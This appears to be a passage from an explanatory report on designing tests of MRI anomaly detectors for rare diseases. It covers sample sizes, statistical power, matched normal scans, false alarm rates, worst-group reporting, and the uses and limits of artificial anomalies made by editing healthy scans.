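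With 100 diseases, the hospital gets a good estimate of the average and will almost certainly include several diseases the detector is weak on, but it can't be sure which ones they are. The detector would miss all three scans for about eight diseases. It would really be weak on about seven of them, and would have missed the other's scans through bad luck. The hospital could then collect 20 more scans of each of these eight diseases. It should judge them on the new scans alone, because it chose these diseases for their misses on the old scans, and some of those misses may have been bad luck.

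To find out whether rare diseases are harder to detect, the hospital also needs scans of common ones. Suppose it collects 300 scans covering all 20 common diseases on its list, matched to the rare scans by scanner, type of MRI and patient age, and the detector catches 85% of them. The test with 100 rare diseases would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between common and rare diseases if the true gap were about 11 points. With 10 rare diseases, the gap would have to be about 22 points. The true gap here is 15 points, so only the test with 100 diseases would be likely to detect it.

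The hospital should also add 300 normal scans matched in the same way. If the detector raises an alarm on 30 of them, its false alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. Developers would set the alarm threshold using separate normal scans and scans of ten other diseases, so that the final test stays hidden from them.

The report should also include the score for the worst group of diseases. The score for the worst disease would be uninformative, because with three scans each, several diseases will score zero. The hospital could divide the 100 diseases into five groups of 20 before the test, such as metabolic, vascular and congenital diseases. Even if all five groups were equally hard, the worst would score about 8 points below the average by chance. A larger difference would be a reason to test that group again with new scans.

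Testing a few diseases in depth is still better if the hospital needs a decision about those diseases, for example because it specialises in treating them.

### Artificial anomalies

Testers may be unable to find many real scans of a rare disease. They can instead alter scans of healthy people, as the organisers of MOOD did for some of their test cases. Testers can make any number of artificial anomalies this way, and they know exactly where each one is. A newly altered scan also can't have been in a model's training data. The normal and anomalous scans can be almost perfectly matched, because testers can compare the same scan with and without the change.

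But the anomalies may not look like any real disease. Mayer and colleagues point out that a shortage of real examples could make it hard to create realistic artificial ones. A detector might also respond to traces of the editing, such as a slightly blurred edge. Testers can check for this by running the same editing software on healthy scans without adding an anomaly. If the detector flags these scans too, its score on the artificial anomalies is too high.

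Testers could also create artificial versions of diseases that have enough real scans, then check whether the same diseases are easy or hard to detect in both sets. If the results agree well, artificial scores would be more believable for diseases without real scans, though those diseases might still be harder to imitate.

Artificial anomalies work best for testing whether a model can flag or locate something unusual. They are less suitable for testing diagnosis, because an invented anomaly has no correct diagnosis, and an imitation of a real disease can include only the signs its makers already know.
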